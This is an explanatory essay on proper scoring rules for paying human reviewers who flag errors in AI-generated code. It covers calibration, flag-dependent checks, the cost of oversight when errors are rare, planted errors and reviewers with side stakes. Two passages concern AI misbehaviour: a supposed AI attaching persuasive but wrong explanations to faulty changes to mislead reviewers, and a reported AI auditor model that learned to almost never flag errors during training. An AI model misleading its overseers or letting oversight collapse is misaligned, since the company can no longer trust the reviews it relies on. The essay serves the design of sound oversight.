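# Proper scoring rules for human reviewers who flag AI errors, and how collusion breaks them

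## Error flags, calibration and scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the outcome that follows into a number. If that number sets a person's pay, a strictly proper scoring rule makes their expected pay highest only when they state the probability they actually believe. Meteorologists devised such rules in the middle of the twentieth century to judge weather forecasts, and economists and psychologists later used them to find out what people believe. The same rules can be used to pay people who check the work of AI systems. The reviewer states how likely an output is to be wrong, and their pay depends on that probability and whether a later check finds an error.

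Suppose a software company has an AI system write 1,000 code changes a week. The AI is the system under review. The people who read each change before release are the reviewers, and the company, which pays them and acts on their reports, is the principal. For each change, a reviewer states the probability that it contains an error, and this number is the error flag. In a typical week, 100 of the changes contain an error, a base rate of 10%. After the flags are submitted, senior engineers pick some of the changes at random, regardless of their flags, and test them thoroughly enough to determine whether each contains an error. Their finding is the verdict, and the company scores the reviewers against it.

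The company wants each error flag to be a probability so that it can weigh the cost of rewriting a change against the risk of releasing a faulty one. Suppose sending a change back for rewriting costs $200 and releasing a faulty one costs $1,000. Sending a change back is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 20%, so the company compares each error flag with 20% to get a yes-or-no flag. If the cost of releasing an error rises to $2,000, the threshold drops to 10% and the company can keep using the same flags. This works only if the flags are calibrated, so that, for example, 20% of the changes flagged at 20% contain errors.

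University courses already use a similar system. *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) studies peer grading, in which students review one another's homework and an instructor later reviews some of the same submissions. One of the rules it tests scores a student as one minus the squared difference between the student's mark and the instructor's.

### Calibration and resolution

A reviewer is calibrated if about 30% of the changes they flag at 30% turn out to contain an error, and likewise at every other level. Some theorists, including Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, instead call a report calibrated when it equals the reporter's own belief. Here, "calibration" always refers to long-run frequencies, and "honesty" means that a reviewer's report matches their belief. A reviewer who sincerely puts the chance of an error at 30% for a kind of change that contains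 one half the time is honest but badly calibrated.

A reviewer can be calibrated without being able to tell which changes contain errors. A reviewer who never opens the code and flags every change at 10% is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the changes contain an error. With the threshold at 20%, the company would send nothing back and release all 100 errors. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same point about weather forecasts that repeat the historical average. These forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread probability widely across the possible outcomes.

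The Brier score makes it possible to measure the missing quality. It charges a reviewer (p − y)², where p is the error flag and y is 1 if the verdict is an error and 0 if it is not. Sort the changes into groups by the flag they received. Group k makes up a share wₖ of all changes, the reviewer flagged it at pₖ, and errors occur in it with frequency oₖ. Within the group the average charge comes to (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaging over the groups, with b for the base rate, gives

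mean Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is miscalibration. The second, which is subtracted from the penalty, is resolution, the extent to which the reviewer has sorted the changes into groups with different error rates. The third depends only on how uncertain the work is to begin with, so no reviewer can change it. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the same three-way split for proper rules in general.

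Three imaginary reviewers show how the terms trade off. Each judges the same 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty. The first gives every change a 10% chance of being faulty. The second reads the code and picks out 200 suspicious changes, of which 80 are faulty, and gives these a 40% chance and the other 800 a 2.5% chance. The third sorts the changes into the same two groups but is overconfident, giving them chances of 80% and 0%.

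| Reviewer | Miscalibration | Resolution | Mean Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Sorts, calibrated | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 |
| Sorts, overconfident | 0.0325 | 0.0225 | 0.1000 |

The overconfident reviewer scores worse than the base-rate reviewer, who read nothing. Yet the company would much rather employ the overconfident one, because it can learn from a few months of verdicts that this person's 80% means 40% and correct for it. The base-rate reviewer's flags contain no information to recover. The company would miss this difference if it looked only at the total score.

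The meteorologist Glenn Brier, after whom the score is named, gave a similar real example in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It lists ten forecasts of rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20% every time, as a slightly wrong climate record might suggest, would have scored 0.44. (Brier added the penalties for rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice those used here.) He also cautioned that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, because one also has to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0% or 100%.

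The third term distorts comparisons between reviewers who saw different work. A reviewer assigned to code where 30% of changes are faulty starts from 0.21, while one assigned to code where 2% are faulty starts from about 0.02. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the usual correction in meteorology, a "skill score" that divides a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the greatest improvement possible. Skill scores of this form are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from gaming them fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. Subtracting an amount the company fixed beforehand keeps a proper score proper, because the reviewer's reports can't change that amount.

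### Why the obvious payment fails

The simplest way to pay for a flag is in proportion to it. Suppose the company pays $5 times p when the verdict is an error and nothing otherwise. A reviewer then does best by flagging every change at 100%. Paying $5 times (1 − p) on changes that turn out clean looks like a repair, but it only moves the exaggeration elsewhere. A reviewer who believes the chance of an error is q now expects, per dollar at stake,

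qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p.

The expected score is a straight line in p, so it is highest at one end. For a belief of 30%, the honest flag scores 0.58 on average and a flag of zero scores 0.70. Reviewers maximize their expected score by flagging 0% when they think an error is less likely than not, and 100% when they think it is more likely than not. In a queue where one change in ten is faulty, few beliefs exceed 50%, so a reviewer with excellent judgement would flag nearly everything at zero. Penalizing the absolute difference between flag and verdict, rather than its square, is equivalent to this rule.

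Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and note that it is improper "despite its intuitive appeal". *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi, 2026) proves that several popular distance measures for judging probabilistic classifiers are also improper. Brier had seen how improper scores affect forecasters, who found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their score than to analyse the weather. He called the result "hedging" or "playing the system".

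### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Squaring the distance removes the problem. Let the company pay $5 × (1 − (p − y)²) for each change that receives a verdict. A reviewer who believes q and states p expects a Brier charge of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Multiplying out both sides confirms the equality. The second term does not contain p, so the reviewer cannot change it. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the honest flag is the unique best report. Because this holds for every belief q, the rule is strictly proper. A rule is merely proper if no report does better than the honest one but another may tie with it.

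If a reviewer believes the chance of an error is 30% but states 10%, the expected charge rises from 0.21 to 0.25. That is a loss of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04 per unit of pay, or 20 cents when $5 is at stake. The penalty shrinks quickly for smaller departures, and stating 25% loses only 0.0025 per unit, a little over one cent. The company loses more. Because 10% is below its threshold, it releases a change with an expected error cost of $300 (a 30% chance of a $1,000 error) when it could have paid $200 for a rewrite, so the misreport costs it $100 in expectation. Multiplying the payment by a constant keeps the rule strictly proper and raises the penalty for misreporting in proportion, but it also raises the wage bill.

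The logarithmic score pays the logarithm of the probability the reviewer gave to the actual outcome, which is ln p after an error and ln(1 − p) after a clean verdict. If the reviewer believes the probability of an error is q, the expected payment is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), falls steadily as p grows and equals zero only at p = q, so the expected payment has its single maximum there. Stating 10% when the belief is 30% lowers the expected payment by about 0.154. This figure is in logarithmic units, so comparing it directly with the Brier loss of 0.04 means little until the company sets a dollar value for each score's unit.

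The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare errors. If a reviewer believes the risk of an error is 1% but states 0.1%, the expected loss from understating it is 0.00008 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the logarithmic score. If the change does turn out faulty, the Brier charge is 0.98 for stating 1% and 0.998 for stating 0.1%, while the logarithmic payment drops from −4.6 to −6.9. This favors the logarithmic score for a company that needs to tell a one-in-a-hundred risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. But a reviewer who states 0% and is wrong owes an infinite amount. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, see the lack of a lower bound on payments as a reason not to use the logarithmic rule in contracts. They propose adding a small constant inside the logarithms, which limits the loss and keeps the rule strictly proper.

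Neither proof requires the reviewer to be well informed. The Brier score even tolerates some noise in the verdict. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, ask language models how strongly each part of a question influenced their answer, then replace that part a few times and count how often the answer changes, which gives a rough estimate of the true influence. As long as the estimate is right on average, the expected penalty equals the squared distance between the report and the true influence, plus the variance of the estimate, which does not depend on the report. The reporters in that study are AI models, but the algebra is the same for a human reviewer. A check that errs in one direction, however, changes which report is best. If the senior engineers miss one error in five and never raise a false alarm, a reviewer who believes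 there is a 30% chance of an error can expect to earn most by stating 24%, the probability that the verdict will be "error". The payment elicits a belief about the verdict, which is useful to the principal only so far as the verdict tracks the truth.

### Savage's form

The Brier and logarithmic scores belong to a large family, and one construction yields all of it. Draw a strictly convex function G over the probabilities from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that bends upwards everywhere. When the reviewer states p, draw the tangent to the curve at p. Pay the height of this tangent at 1 if the verdict is an error, and its height at 0 if it is not. With G′ for the slope of G, the two payments in Gneiting and Raftery's statement of the rule are

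payment after an error = G(p) + (1 − p)G′(p)

payment after a clean verdict = G(p) − pG′(p).

A reviewer who believes q expects q times the first payment plus 1 − q times the second. That average is simply the height of the tangent at q, namely G(p) + (q − p)G′(p). A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so no tangent is as high at q as the one that touches the curve there, and the reviewer gets that tangent by stating q. A misreport costs the gap between curve and tangent:

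expected loss = G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)G′(p).

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, G(p) = p² − p. At 0.3 the curve has height −0.21 and the tangent drawn at 0.1 has height −0.25, so the gap is 0.04, the same loss as before. For the logarithmic score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

Conversely, every strictly proper rule comes from some such G, setting aside rules with infinite payments in the wrong places. For any fixed report, the expected payment is a straight line in the reviewer's belief. Let G(q) be the highest payment that a reviewer with belief q can expect. G is then the maximum of a set of straight lines, so it is convex. If G is straight over some interval, two different reports do equally well for some belief, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a rule might pay a reviewer a fixed sum for leaning the right way, above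 or below 50%. Its G consists of two straight pieces that meet at one half, so a reviewer who believes 30% expects the same payment from reporting 5% as from reporting 30%.

The more sharply G curves at a belief q, the more expected score a reviewer loses by misreporting slightly. The loss is roughly half the second derivative of G at q times the square of the misreport. For the Brier score, the second derivative is 2 everywhere. For the logarithmic score, it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at a belief of 50% and about 101 at 1%. A company that cares mainly about which side of 20% a change falls on could choose a G that curves most sharply around 20%. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can also rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is, so which reviewer ranks best may depend on a rule chosen for convenience.

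Brier published the quadratic score in 1950, after the Weather Bureau had tried it for several months on six-hour rain forecasts and some forecasters had been dismayed by how seldom they could predict rain with confidence. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated the general idea of properness in 1956 and characterised the rules that have it. Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy apparently gave the property its name in 1968. In 1971 the statistician Leonard Savage made these rules part of the foundations of subjective probability, and the convex construction is usually named after him. Gneiting and Raftery's review, whose journal version appeared in 2007, extended the result from lists of possible outcomes to outcomes of almost any kind. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open now scores its users with Brier's rule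 and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof that honest reporting maximizes a reviewer's expected score is correct and takes a few lines of algebra. Applying it to the reviewers at the software company requires six assumptions about their situation.

1. A verdict arrives, and whether it arrives does not depend on the report. The engineers in the example draw changes at random for this reason. If they tested only the changes with high flags, a reviewer could avoid being scored by flagging low, a problem that Zhang and colleagues analyse for AI models.

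2. The score is the reviewer's only stake. A reviewer whose bonus, workload or next contract also depends on whether the change ships is, as Lovén and Tarkoma put it for AI systems that seek approval, paid twice for one report.

3. The reviewer maximises expected money. Under the Brier score a flag of 50% brings the same payment whatever the verdict, so someone who dislikes risk has a reason to shade every flag towards the middle.

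4. Forming the belief costs nothing. The proof begins with a reviewer who already holds a belief q. Reading the code takes time, and a reviewer who skips it can still state the base rate in perfect honesty.

5. Each reviewer acts alone. Chun and Shachter prove that people who hold different beliefs and coordinate their reports can raise their combined payment whatever the outcome, even though the rule is strictly proper for each of them separately.

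6. The party under review does not shape the reviewer's evidence. If the AI attaches a persuasive but wrong explanation to a faulty change, the reviewer may come to believe 2% and honestly state 2%. The scoring rule has then done all it can do, and the flag is still wrong.

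## Theory of checking outputs when errors are rare

The software company's engineers test randomly chosen changes, regardless of the reviewers' flags. This keeps reviewers honest but is a poor way to catch errors. If one change in a hundred is faulty, about 99 of every 100 random tests will only confirm that the code is sound, so the company would rather test the changes that reviewers find suspicious. Rare errors also give reviewers less reason to read the code, since a reviewer who reports the base rate without looking will score well almost every time.

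### Checks that depend on the flag

Suppose the engineers test every change flagged at 20% or more and only 5% of the others, and the company deducts the Brier charge from a reviewer's pay only for tested changes. A reviewer who believes a change has a 30% chance of being faulty expects a charge of 0.21 for reporting 30%. Reporting 19% would bring an expected charge of 0.222 if the change were tested, but the engineers test only 5% of such changes, so the expected charge drops to 0.011. The reviewer therefore does best to report almost every change below 20%.

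The distortion reverses if the company pays for good scores and pays nothing when there is no verdict. With $5 at stake, a reviewer who honestly reports a 2% chance of error earns about 25 cents on average, because the engineers seldom test such a change. Reporting 20% instead guarantees a test and earns an average of $4.74. Reviewers would then overwhelm the engineers with sound code to test.

The company can remove both distortions by dividing each score by the chance that the change would be tested. Write π(p) for the chance that the engineers test a change flagged at p, and S(p, y) for the score when the verdict is y. If the company applies S(p, y)/π(p) after a test and nothing otherwise, the average over the random draw is

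π(p) × S(p, y)/π(p) + (1 − π(p)) × 0 = S(p, y).

This holds whether or not the change is faulty, so the reviewer's average penalty is the ordinary Brier score, and the honest flag is again the unique best report. In the example, the penalty on a change flagged below 20% is multiplied by twenty when the engineers test it. The average penalty for the 19% flag is again 0.222, compared with 0.21 for the honest flag.

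The argument requires π(p) > 0 for every possible flag p, since no weight can make up for a test that never happens. The company must also know π(p) and, once the flag is submitted, use that probability to choose at random whether to test the change. If the engineers instead pick low-flagged changes that look odd to them, the weights are wrong.

Even done properly, weighting makes pay erratic. With $5 at stake, a reviewer who flags a faulty change at 10% owes $81 if the engineers test it, and would owe $405 if the engineers tested only 1% of low-flagged changes. People who dislike risk may distort their flags to avoid such losses. The company could instead base pay only on a random draw from the whole queue and use its other verdicts only to fix code. This needs no weights but discards most of what the engineers learn about the reviewers.

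Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, propose a protocol of this kind for training AI models. One model, the solver, answers a question or abstains. Another, the auditor, flags the answer as wrong or lets it pass. A judge, which could be a person or a structured debate between models, checks every flagged answer and checks each unflagged answer with probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither model can see it. An auditor that never flags anything can't hide all the solver's errors, because the judge still sees a share ρ of them on average, and the designers can penalise both models for each one it sees. Answers the judge doesn't check don't count as correct.

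To estimate the whole system's performance, Agarwal and colleagues give each judged answer a weight of 1 if the auditor flagged it and 1/ρ if the auditor let it pass, where ρ is the chance that an unflagged answer is judged. They leave the auditor's exact reward open, but the weight matters for the reward too. Suppose the company wants an answer flagged whenever the chance of an error exceeds 20%, and charges the reviewer $1 for a false flag and $4 for a miss. A reviewer who puts the chance of an error at q expects to lose (1 − q) × $1 by flagging and q × $4 × ρ by staying silent. If ρ is 5%, silence is cheaper until q reaches 83%. Charging $80 for each exposed miss, which is $4 divided by 5%, brings the threshold back to 20%.

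### When the verdict can be wrong

A reviewer scored against fallible tests does best to state the probability that the verdict will be "error". That happens either when a change is faulty and the test catches it, or when a change is sound and the test raises a false alarm. For a reviewer who believes q, the best flag is therefore

q × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − q) × (false alarm rate).

Suppose the engineers miss 20% of errors and wrongly mark 5% of sound changes as faulty. A reviewer who thinks a change has a 30% chance of being faulty then gets the best expected score by flagging it at 27.5%, which is close enough to do little harm. If the reviewer thinks the chance is 1%, the best flag is 5.75%. If 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, the engineers would confirm eight errors and mark about 50 sound changes as faulty, so the reviewer mostly learns to predict the engineers' mistakes.

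If the company knows both rates, it can recover the belief by subtracting the false alarm rate from the flag and dividing the result by 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate. This works as long as the test rejects faulty changes more often than sound ones. Agarwal and colleagues make only this assumption about their judge, too. Surrogate scoring rules build a similar correction into the payment. When errors are rare, though, small mistakes in the assumed rates matter a great deal. If the engineers' false alarm rate is really 4% and the company believes it is 5%, a reviewer with a belief of 1% will flag 4.8%, and the correction will give a probability slightly below zero.

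The formula also treats every faulty change as equally likely to be missed. Engineers who trained alongside the reviewers, or who use the same AI tool, are likely to miss the same errors as the reviewers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and 30 of those contain a kind of error that neither reviewers nor engineers recognise. A reviewer flags 200 suspicious changes, which include the other 70 faulty ones, at 35% and the remaining 800 at zero. The engineers confirm the 70 and find nothing else, so the reviewer looks perfectly calibrated.

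Yet 30 of the 800 supposedly safe changes, or 3.75%, are faulty. Correcting for the engineers' overall miss rate of 30% makes the flags less accurate, because it raises the 35% flags, which were right, to 50% and leaves the zeros at zero. A reviewer who recognises the hidden errors has no reason to report them, because the reviewer loses money when a high flag is followed by a clean verdict. More verdicts from the same engineers would not reveal the problem, so the company needs a judge who misses different errors, or changes whose true state it knows in some other way.

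### What it costs to have someone read

Now suppose the verdicts are perfect and the engineers test every change. A reviewer who reads nothing can state the base rate, b, and expect a Brier charge of b(1 − b). A reviewer who inspects the code perfectly reduces the charge to zero. If the company pays M × (1 − charge) for each change, perfect inspection is worth at most M × b(1 − b) to the reviewer. At the 10% base rate and $5 payment used so far, this is 45 cents. Imperfect inspection is worth M times its resolution. The calibrated reviewer who sorted changes into 40% and 2.5% groups had a resolution of 0.0225, and so would gain only 11 cents from reading.

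If perfect inspection costs the reviewer $1 in time and trouble, M has to be at least $11 when 10% of changes are faulty, about $101 when 1% are, and about $1,001 when 0.1% are. Nearly all of this money is wasted, because when 1% of changes are faulty, a reviewer who never opens the code still collects about $100 per change.

At 1,000 changes a week, the company would pay $101,000 for reading that actually costs $1,000. The ten faulty changes would cost $10,000 if released and $2,000 if rewritten, so reading saves $8,000. That is well above the true cost of the reading but far below what the company would have to pay for it, so the company would drop the review.

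Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. The better the AI, the more a firm must pay people to check it, and Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that this price "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises the pair's conclusion that a rational firm may limit its use of AI, accept occasional failures without review, or even prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people alert. The finance scholars Colliard and Zhao identify the same mechanism as a free-riding effect. A better machine raises the chance of success even when the worker shirks, so the firm has to leave the worker a larger surplus to make effort worthwhile.

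Cachon and Bastani also argue that firms do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. The Brier score calculation supports this. If all ten faulty changes are in a recognisable group of 100, the base rate in that group is 10%. The company can then pay reviewers about $11 for each of those 100 changes, or $1,100 a week, and leave the other 900 unreviewed. Quicker inspection lowers the bill in the same proportion.

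Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the AI errs with probability b, and the reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 at cost c(e). The reviewer finds and corrects an error with probability d(e). The final output is correct with probability 1 − b(1 − d(e)), so effort can raise this probability by at most b.

Suppose the principal pays a fixed amount W for every correct output. Extra effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate W × b × d′(e), where d′ is the slope of d, and raises the reviewer's cost at the rate c′(e). To sustain a given effort, W must be at least c′(e)/(b × d′(e)), which grows as 1/b. The principal pays W almost every time, because nearly every output is correct with or without the reviewer. Yin and colleagues prove that the expected payment grows at least as fast as 1/b under any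 linear scheme with a risk-neutral reviewer and no negative payments.

Their other impossibility theorem covers any payment that depends only on which final outputs are correct, including bonuses for overall accuracy, random spot checks and rewards for agreeing with other reviewers. For a risk-neutral reviewer, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to log(1/b). This bound grows much more slowly than 1/b. When the error rate b falls from 1% to 0.1%, 1/b rises tenfold, while log(1/b) rises by 50%. The required payment still grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

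The model leaves room for cheaper schemes because it bases a reviewer's pay on whether the final output is correct. A company with a verdict on the AI's own output can distinguish a caught error from a change that was already sound, and can pay more for the catch. Suppose reviewers answer only "clean" or "error", and 1% of changes contain errors. The company pays $1.01 for a correct "clean", $100 for a correct "error" and nothing for a wrong answer. A reviewer who always gives the same answer earns $1 per change on average, whichever answer it is. One who reads each change and is always right earns $2, so slightly larger payments make the $1 effort of reading worthwhile. As errors become rarer, the average bill stays near $2 per change, but the payment for a catch rises, reaching $1,000 when 0.1% of changes contain errors.

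This scheme fails if the verdicts are noisy. With the engineers' false alarm rate of 5% and miss rate of 20%, a reviewer who always answers "error" would collect $100 on 5.75% of changes, an average of $5.75 per change, which is far more than an honest reader earns. The company must also know the base rate, because the prizes depend on it.

Another way around the general bound is to tailor the payment rule to the error rate, if the company knows it. Yin and colleagues' proof applies one rule at every error rate. At a 1% error rate, the company could pay a bonus of $158, or $1.58 per change, for a batch of 100 changes if none contains an error after review. A reviewer who reads nothing has a 37% chance of the bonus, and one who reads everything perfectly is certain to get it. The difference in expected pay just covers the $100 cost of reading the batch. At a 0.1% error rate, a batch of 1,000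 gives the same incentive for the same $1.58 per change. But missing a single subtle error now loses the reviewer weeks of pay, and a reviewer who suspects they have already missed one has little reason to go on reading.

Research on ordinary annotation contracts gives some reason to be wary of all-or-nothing bonuses. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies payments to people who supply preference data for language models, where the principal checks n samples of their work. The shortfall from the ideal contract shrinks as 1/n when pay is linear in average quality, but more slowly, as 1/√(n log n), when pay has only two levels. However, those rates describe what happens as the number of checks on a given task grows, whereas the paradox arises because the effect of effort shrinks.

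Rare testing and rare errors both raise the bonus needed to motivate a reviewer, and their effects multiply. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a model of payments to AI agents, the smallest bonus that induces effort is the cost of effort divided by the product of the strength of verification and the increase in the success rate that effort brings. Applied to a reviewer whose effort costs $1, with 5% of outputs tested and errors in 1%, the formula gives $1/(0.05 × 0.01), or $2,000 per verified success. Testing less often makes each payment larger but rarer, so the average bill stays the same. The low error rate makes the bill large, because the reviewer would collect on most tested outputs without any effort.

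Agarwal and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind between two AI models. They trained a solver that writes code alongside an auditor that tries to write a test exposing a bug, both built on the same small open model. Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver became more competent, but partway through training the auditor declined to flag 99.7% of the time, and uncaught errors dominated the results. When a controller kept adjusting the rewards, the share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong answer fell from 62% to 29%, partly because the solver learned to abstain when it was likely to fail. These were single training runs, and an AI model under training pressure is only a rough proxy for a paid reviewer.

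People do seem to ease off in a similar way. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), participants put in less effort when they saw confident predictions from an AI. The models assume that reviewers care only about money and avoiding effort, and trials of bonuses test how much of the lost effort pay can restore.

### Planted errors

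Yin and colleagues' remedy is to raise the chance of meeting an error without making the AI worse. For each task, the principal decides by chance, with probability s, whether to replace the AI's output with a wrong one. The reviewer knows s but not which tasks the principal has altered, and earns a bonus R for correcting a planted error. With u for the reviewer's utility from money, the best level of effort satisfies

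s × u(R) × d′(e) = c′(e).

The left side is the reviewer's gain from a little more effort, and the right side is the added burden. The natural error rate b appears on neither side, so effort does not fall even if the AI becomes almost perfect. In the simplest case, with d(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2 and a risk-neutral reviewer, the best effort is s × R. If the principal plants errors in 10% of tasks and pays a bonus of 5 units, the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.5 and catches half of all errors, both planted and natural. The bonuses cost 0.25 units per task on average. Halving the share of planted errors and doubling the bonus produces the same effort.

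Yin and colleagues simulated the scheme on data from an opinion survey and from a study of proteins. For the same statistical precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. It also kept its advantage when the annotators put in only 25% to 75% of the effort the principal had predicted. The simulated annotators follow the model's own formula, so these results don't show that people would respond to planted errors in the same way.

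In their model, the reviewer submits a corrected answer, which is assumed to be impossible to produce without effort. A reviewer who only states a probability can cheat more easily. If the company pays a bonus only for high flags on planted errors, the reviewer's best strategy is to flag every change at 100%, so the company has to score the flags on ordinary changes too. Under the Brier score with a 1% natural error rate, making planted errors 10% of the queue raises the faulty share to 10.9% and lowers the payment needed to buy $1 of perfect inspection from $101 to about $10.30.

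The checking weights matter here too, because the company knows the answer for every planted error but has the engineers test only some of the ordinary changes. Suppose a queue of 1,000 changes contains 100 planted errors, and the company scores all of them plus a random 5% of the 900 ordinary changes, or 45. About 69% of the scored changes are then faulty, so a reviewer who reads nothing would score best by giving every change a 69% chance of being faulty. Counting each score on an ordinary change twenty times removes this incentive.

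Planted errors work only if reviewers have to read the code to find them. Otherwise, reviewers can collect the bonus for the planted errors and ignore the other changes. Yin and colleagues show that a reviewer's effort on an unaltered task depends on how likely they think it is that the principal has altered it. If reviewers put this probability at 8% when 10% of tasks are altered, their effort in the simple case drops by a fifth. If they know a task is unaltered, they put no effort into it.

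The principal can plant errors by altering the AI's current output, which takes little effort but may leave traces. It can also reuse genuine mistakes that reviewers caught in the past. These look natural, but the supply is limited, and an AI that has since improved may no longer make them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, uses alterations that resemble ordinary slips, such as transposed digits, a figure from the wrong quarter or another company's figure. The size of a numerical alteration matters because a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a tiny discrepancy, while even a careless one will notice a huge one. A planted error that is easier to fix than a natural one can still serve its purpose if finding it takes the same reading.

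Another way to handle rare errors is to pay reviewers for the checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) considers rewarding verification that the principal can observe, rather than the accuracy of the result. This is easiest when checking leaves a record. In *Counting the Bandages*, for example, the reviewer must look up company figures one line at a time, and the researchers count the lookups. But a reviewer can open every file without thinking about any of them, so a record of activity is weaker evidence of careful reading than a caught error is.

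### Correcting the flags for planted errors

An honest reviewer who knows that 10% of the changes in the queue contain planted errors should account for this when estimating the probability that a change contains an error. The resulting estimate is too high for an ordinary change. The company needs the probability for ordinary changes, because those are the ones it might release.

In a queue of 1,000 changes, the company plants errors in 100. At the natural error rate of 1%, nine of the other 900 are also faulty, so nine of the 109 errors in the queue are natural. Among the changes that a calibrated reviewer gives a 50% probability of being faulty, there is one error for every sound change. If planted errors look just like natural ones, only 9/109 of the errors in this group are natural. Removing the planted errors leaves 0.083 errors for every sound change, so the probability that a remaining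 change is faulty is 7.6%.

The same reasoning works for any flag. Convert the flag to odds by dividing it by one minus itself, then multiply by the share of errors that are natural:

odds for an ordinary change = odds stated × (1 − s)b / (s + (1 − s)b).

Dividing the result by one plus itself turns the odds back into a probability.

| Honest flag in the mixed queue | Chance that an ordinary change is faulty |
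|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 75% | 20% |
| 95% | 61% |

The company's 20% threshold therefore corresponds to a flag of about 75%. If the company forgot the correction and sent back ordinary changes flagged at 20%, it would spend $200 on each rewrite to avoid an expected loss of $20.

The company could avoid the correction by asking reviewers for the chance of an error assuming the change is ordinary. But it could then score those flags only on ordinary changes, and the Brier payment for reading would fall back to its level at a 1% error rate. To keep reviewers working, the company would need to pay a separate bonus for planted errors.

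The correction fails if reviewers can recognise the planted errors. They would give those a 100% chance of being faulty and judge the rest as ordinary changes, so a report of 50% on an ordinary change would already be accurate. The company would still lower it to 7.6% and release a change with a 50% chance of being faulty.

The company can detect this by having the engineers test the ordinary changes flagged near 50%. About 8 in 100 should be faulty if reviewers can't tell planted errors from natural ones, and about half if they can. Flags near zero are much harder to check. Even if reviewers gave low flags to all nine natural errors in a week's queue, testing 5% of the changes with low flags would find only about one error every two weeks.

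## Theory of reviewers who gain from the verdict

Low flags are hard to check, and they are also the flags that anyone who gains from the code's release would like to see. The company's reviewers may gain from it if the AI's developer pays them, if they hope for later work from the developer, or if they own a share in the project. The scoring rule stays strictly proper in all these cases, but the reviewer now has a second source of income that depends on the same flag, and does best by maximising the sum of that income and the score.

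### Why small lies pay

Let the company pay b × (1 − (p − y)²) on a change, where p is the flag and y is 1 if the verdict is an error. Here b is a sum of money, no longer the base rate. The reviewer also gains s dollars for each unit by which the flag falls, so flagging 0% instead of 100% brings in the whole of s. Leaving out amounts that do not depend on the flag, a reviewer who believes q expects

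−b(p − q)² − sp.

The slope of this expression is −2b(p − q) − s, which is zero at

p = q − s/(2b).

With b at $10 and s at $2, or two cents for each percentage point, the reviewer lowers every flag by 10 points, so a belief of 30% becomes a flag of 20%. The lie costs 10 cents in score and brings in 20 cents. In general it costs s²/(4b) and brings in twice as much. The cost grows with the square of the lie and the gain grows in proportion to the lie, so a small enough lie always pays, however small s is. A larger b shrinks the lie but doesn't eliminate it. To hold the distortion to one point when s is $2, the company needs a b of $100.

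If every flag is 10 points too low, the company can add 10 points back. Lovén and Tarkoma note that under the Brier score, with a linear stake like this one, a single published constant restores honest readings as long as no report hits the end of the scale. In the company's queue many would, because a reviewer with a $2 stake reports zero for every change that seems less than 10% likely to be faulty, which covers 800 of the 1,000 changes in the earlier example. The company then can't tell a 1% belief from a 9% belief. The company may also take a long time to notice the problem, because the number of verdicts needed to detect a distortion grows with the inverse square of its size. A shift of one point takes about a hundred times as many verdicts to detect as a shift of ten.

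The logarithmic score behaves better at the bottom of the scale. If the company pays b times the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the best flag p satisfies

q = p + (s/b) × p(1 − p).

With s/b at 0.2 as before, a belief of 30% becomes a flag of 26%, and a belief of 1% becomes a flag of 0.83%. A reviewer with any doubt never flags zero, because doing so risks an infinite loss. A company that knows s/b can therefore recover every belief from the formula. For other scores, Lovén and Tarkoma's approximation for small stakes gives a shift of s divided by the product of b and the second derivative of Savage's G.

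### When the flag decides

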